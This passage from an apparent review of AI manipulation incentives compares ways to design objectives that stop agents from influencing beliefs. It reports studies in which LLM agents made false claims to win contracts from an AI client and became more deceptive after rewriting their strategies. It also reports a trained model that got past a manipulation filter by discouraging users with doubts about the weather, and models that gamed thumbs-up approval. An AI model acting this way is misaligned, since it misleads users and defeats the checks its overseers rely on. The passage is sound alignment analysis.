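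The researchers had told the AI to persuade people, so these experiments measure its ability to persuade, not whether it would manipulate anyone without being told to. Persuading by supplying accurate facts isn't manipulation under most definitions. But the results weaken a common defence of rewarding influence, which is that listeners will learn to ignore a speaker who misleads them, because listeners can learn this only if they eventually notice they were misled.

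### When the listener is another AI agent

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts from an AI client. Each bidder had information about its own abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, received only the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o received both and recorded false claims. Across 50 scenarios, six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single bids, even without permission to deceive, but they won with false claims in only 2% to 10% of cases.

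The agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their own strategies. Where the instructions permitted deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the rewrite, and its bids became more deceptive. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their setup allowed only one revision, too few to show that a strategy lasts. However, when bidders could question each other over several turns, permission to deceive lowered the win rate in six of seven pairings and left it unchanged in the other.

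The deception rate counts any session with a false statement, although the paper defines deception as requiring an intention to mislead. The rate would therefore include a model that sincerely overstates its abilities. This makes the experiment better evidence that AI clients accept false claims than that bidders set out to deceive them.

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that persuading an AI agent about something unrelated to a later task can change how it carries out that task, even when the finished work looks normal. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examines how persuasion spreads through groups consisting only of language models. In such a group, agent A could change what agent C does by influencing agent B, and a measure based only on B's next action would miss this effect.

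### Removing the path through beliefs

One way to prevent manipulation is to leave the incentive to manipulate out of the objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) mark part of the world, such as somebody's political views, as "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and an agent could easily influence it for the worse. The agent may still respond to the delicate part, but it gets no credit for the benefits of changing it.

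To score an action a, the method asks what return the agent would get if everything followed from a except the delicate part, which develops as it would have under a default action ā:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U\big(a,\; Z(\bar a)\big)\,\big]$$

U is the agent's return, and Z(ā) is how the delicate part would have developed under the default.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent calculates as if they would still be in the way after a push, so it has no incentive to push them and takes the long route. It will still take the short route if the person ends up in the river by accident.

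The grain market example shows what else the method can remove. The default action is waiting, and B's opinion of A and C's opinion of B's grain are both marked as delicate. As before, an accepted offer is worth 0.5 two steps later, and the discount factor is 0.9. The good deed reduces A's reward by 0.1 and raises the probability of acceptance from 0.3 to 0.6. The false rumour about damp grain raises the probability by the same amount without reducing A's reward. A can also cheat B on a payment, which gains A 0.1 now and lowers the probability of acceptance to 0.

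| Act | Ordinary objective | No credit through any opinion | No credit through what A says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deed | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| False rumour | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating on a payment | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Giving A no credit for changing opinions removes the good effects of reputation along with the bad ones. A has nothing to gain from the rumour, but it also stops doing good deeds and starts to cheat, because others' bad opinion of it no longer counts against it.

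The narrower version in the last column might avoid this. It removes only the path from A's statements to other people's beliefs, so A still gains or loses from what they learn by watching how it behaves. This is an inference from the method, which Farquhar and colleagues didn't test in this setting. A would still have a reason to do good deeds for show, and would have no reason to warn C when B's grain really is damp.

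The calculation also needs a causal model of how B's acceptance depends on B's opinion, and of how that opinion would have developed if A had waited. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step. A simulation can supply them, but the result then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

Even a perfect calculation removes only the agent's incentive to influence people. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation service where users became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the change in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but tastes changed even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

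### Penalising changes in beliefs

A penalty for changing people's beliefs would give A a reason to avoid influence, instead of merely no reason to seek it. The designer must first choose what to compare the new belief with. The easiest choice is the belief that B started with:

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,\big|\,\text{B's belief now} - \text{B's belief at the start}\,\big|$$

Suppose B at first gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that C pays its debts, and C does pay them. If A shows B the full record and B's belief rises to 0.9, the penalty is 0.4λ. A lie that lowers the belief to 0.1 incurs the same penalty, because the penalty depends only on how far the belief moves, not whether it moves towards the truth.

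This comparison also gives A a reason to keep B ignorant. If B is about to read the record without A's help, B's belief will rise to 0.9 and A will incur the penalty unless A hides the record.

Comparing B's belief with what B would have believed without A removes that incentive, because A is no longer penalised for what B learns alone. But this comparison still penalises A for teaching B. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose mathematics exercises for students, and these systems are useful only because they change what students know. A penalty on changes in attainable utility also requires choosing what to compare against.

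The meaning of "without A" is also unclear. For a recommender, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with random recommendations, items in date order, a competitor's service or no service at all. People's views might become more extreme under any of these, and a penalty would then encourage the system to let that happen, so choosing the comparison means deciding which changes in people are acceptable.

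### Rewarding only true or welcome influence

A designer could instead reward influence only when A's statements are true or B agrees to be influenced. Someone then has to judge each case, and an agent trained on those judgments may learn what the judge misses.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tested several kinds of instruction for GPT-4o mini, and none was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. This is harder to recognise as manipulation.

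For example, suppose A produces equal numbers of lies and selective reports about C, both equally successful, and a judge catches 90% of the lies but only 20% of the selective reports. If the filter removes everything the judge catches, the remaining training data contain eight selective reports for every lie. Catching more of the lies would raise this ratio without removing any more of the selective reports.

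A judge of truth would also have to consider what A leaves out, which requires knowing C's whole record and what B is likely to infer from part of it. Listeners can't be relied on to do this, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that people barely noticed when claims were false.

Asking for consent avoids having to decide which beliefs are good for B. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a service to affect them, such as how much time they want to spend on it next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The earlier answer is harder for the system to influence. Later approval is much weaker evidence, because a system that changed what somebody wants may also have changed what they approve of. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the models learned to exploit one form of approval, the thumbs up. People may also agree to influence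 in general without understanding the particular method, so their consent doesn't show whether the method was covert.

### Keeping reputation as information

Agents can also use reputation to guide their choices without it being part of their reward, as COOPER's agents do. They are then not rewarded directly for being well regarded, but agent A still has an incentive to mislead agent B whenever B's opinion affects whether A gets credit.

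B's protection then depends heavily on what information it uses to judge buyers. If B judges them by their fence-mending, A can earn credit at little expense and then default. If B judges them by the debts they have paid, A has to pay debts to look reliable, so for as long as it wants more credit, keeping up the appearance costs as much as being honest. B can protect itself further by starting with small loans, so that a good record costs more to build than A could gain by one default. The record also has to come from the payments themselves, not from buyers' reports about one another, or A could still gain by reporting selectively on C.

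In an invented case, A pays 0.1 on each of four small debts to build a record that earns it a loan of 0.3 from B. The record costs A 0.4, so A loses 0.1 overall if it defaults on the loan, assuming the goods it bought with the small loans were worth nothing to it. If the goods were worth the 0.1 it paid each time, the record cost A nothing, and it gains 0.3 by defaulting. B would then need collateral or a penalty that A can't avoid by leaving the market.
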